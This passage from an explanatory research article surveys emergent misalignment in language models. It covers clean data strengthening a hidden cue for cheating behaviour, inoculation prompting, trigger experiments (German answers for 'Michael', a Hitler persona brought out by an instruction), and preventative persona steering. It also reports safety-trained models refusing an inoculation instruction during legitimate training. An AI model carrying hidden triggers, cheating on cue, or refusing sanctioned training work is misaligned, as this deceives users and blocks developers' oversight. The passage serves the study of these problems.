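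Their explanation is that the clean examples provide a contrast. In the bad data, the cheating instruction always appears together with the same kind of task, so the model can't tell which of the two goes with the bad behaviour. Clean examples have the task without the instruction, which leaves the instruction as the distinguishing cue. In a simple statistical model, the share of the behaviour that the cue later brings out is

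L = 1 / [1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q n_c)]

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of bad and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean tasks match the bad ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's initial resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the cue, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 bad examples alone give an L of about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples raises L to 76% if they closely match the bad ones, but leaves it at 3% if they are unrelated.

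A harmless version of the experiment produced a similar pattern. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second model trained on those lists never answered in German. After training on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones for other users, it gave German answers to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael. Training for just as long on the original 5,000 lists alone had no effect, so the extra training time wasn't the cause.

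The misalignment result is less dramatic. It comes from one small model, with three runs for each mixture, and Clarke and colleagues report the worst point of each run. The rate also depended on the type of clean data. It was 9.7% when general instructions replaced the matched answers and 6.0% when mathematics word problems did, the latter no higher than with the bad examples alone.

This experiment comes closest of these to the cancer version, because well-meant data made a hidden fault grow. But the fault came from the bad examples, and the clean ones strengthened it by making the cue easier to learn, not by weakening a defence. Safety data might do the same if a developer's existing data contained bad examples with a cue that the safety examples lacked. Clarke and colleagues didn't test refusals, so this still needs to be checked.

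### Inoculation prompting

Some researchers try to prevent bad behaviour by exposing a model to it during training instead of suppressing it later. In inoculation prompting, each training example includes an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, and the developer leaves that instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this by training GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, with every answer written in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training. When tested without that instruction, the model almost always answered in English and still often used capitals.

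The instruction probably works by making the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so that training changes the weights less. Suppose a model gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.90 when told to speak Spanish. Training pushes up that word's raw score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the instruction reduces that factor from 0.98 to 0.10. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction's meaning matters, since a similar-looking one that didn't mention the unwanted behaviour failed to prevent emergent misalignment.

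Tan and colleagues used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to greatly reduce emergent misalignment from three datasets. The models still learned the narrow task and weren't significantly worse than uninoculated ones at following general instructions. In the Spanish experiment, however, GPT-4.1 didn't learn to use capitals as well as it did without inoculation. A second paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reports that a model trained on playful, brief answers could learn the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. In one case, the inoculation overshot and pushed the model away from the unwanted trait.

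Inoculation prompting works quite differently from a vaccine, which teaches the immune system to recognise a germ and attack it. It reduces how much of the unwanted behaviour the model learns to show without the instruction, but it doesn't teach the model to recognise or resist anything, and the instruction can still bring the behaviour out.

In an extreme example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked its name in the same format as those answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. After inoculation with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time. When the researchers put the instruction back, the rate was close to 100%, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" sometimes triggered the answer. The 31% and the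 near-100% come from different prompts, so part of the increase may come from the models following the instruction.

Inoculation seems to work better the way Anthropic uses it. Anthropic's researchers reported that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately. Misalignment under the original instruction was 21.6% when GPT-4.1 learned from another model's answers and 11.6% when it learned from its own. In a DeepSeek model, training with written reasoning cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%, but the rate was still only 6.3% when the reasoning text was removed from the same data.

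Safety training can also stop inoculation from working. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, tried to inoculate safety-trained models against hate speech, but the models refused the instruction to produce it, and the inoculation failed. Transplant patients on immunosuppressive drugs also respond poorly to vaccines, but for a different reason. The drugs weaken the cells that should respond to the vaccine, whereas a model's refusal prevents the exposure.

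Riché and colleagues got round this by first training a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted behaviour. They attached these weights while the model learned its main task, then discarded them. This worked for hate speech and two other behaviours that an instruction couldn't reliably bring out. The simplest version also left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting. But methods that suppressed more of the unwanted behaviour usually preserved less of the wanted behaviour, so exposure doesn't entirely avoid the trade-off.

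### The persona-vector "vaccine"

Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors uses exposure without an instruction. A persona vector v is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as flattery or a tendency to make things up. During training, the developer adds it to the activity h at one or more layers:

h′ = h + cv

The coefficient c sets the vector's strength. Because the vector already supplies the trait, training pushes the weights less toward producing it. The developer removes the vector before anyone uses the model. This method is called preventative steering, and Anthropic compared it to a vaccine.

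Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, measured how much the method interferes with learning new facts. They taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to invent answers to other questions. With preventative steering, that tendency returned to its original level, and accuracy on the new facts was 79%. When they instead subtracted the vector while the finished model was answering, accuracy fell to 37%.

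Preventative steering didn't lower the model's MMLU score at any strength tested. But it made the model 14 points less accurate on the new facts, a far larger drop than chance in the choice of 1,000 facts could explain. A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed this drop. The method also barely affected MMLU when the training data was harmless.

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) then checked whether the steering affected refusal. They trained three models on data that encouraged them to flatter or make things up, with different amounts of steering. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B without steering and with the strongest steering. All the figures measure unsafe behaviour, so lower is better.

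| Trait and test | No steering | Strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Invention: HarmBench | 91.2% | 6.3% |
| Flattery: HarmBench | 48% | 48% |
| Flattery: StrongReject | 67% | 61% |
| Flattery: harmful XSTest prompts | 42% | 59% |

The rise on XSTest supports the infection version most directly, because a treatment for flattery made the model comply with more harmful requests. If Tang and colleagues used all 200 of XSTest's harmful prompts, the 17-point increase is about 3.4 standard errors, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. But they trained only one model at each strength, and the other two tests didn't show the same harm. Steering against invention made all three models much safer on HarmBench, partly because the data used to teach invention had badly damaged their refusals.

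Treating one fault can therefore weaken or strengthen a model's defence against another. MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points within each series of runs, so a test of general knowledge would not have detected either effect.
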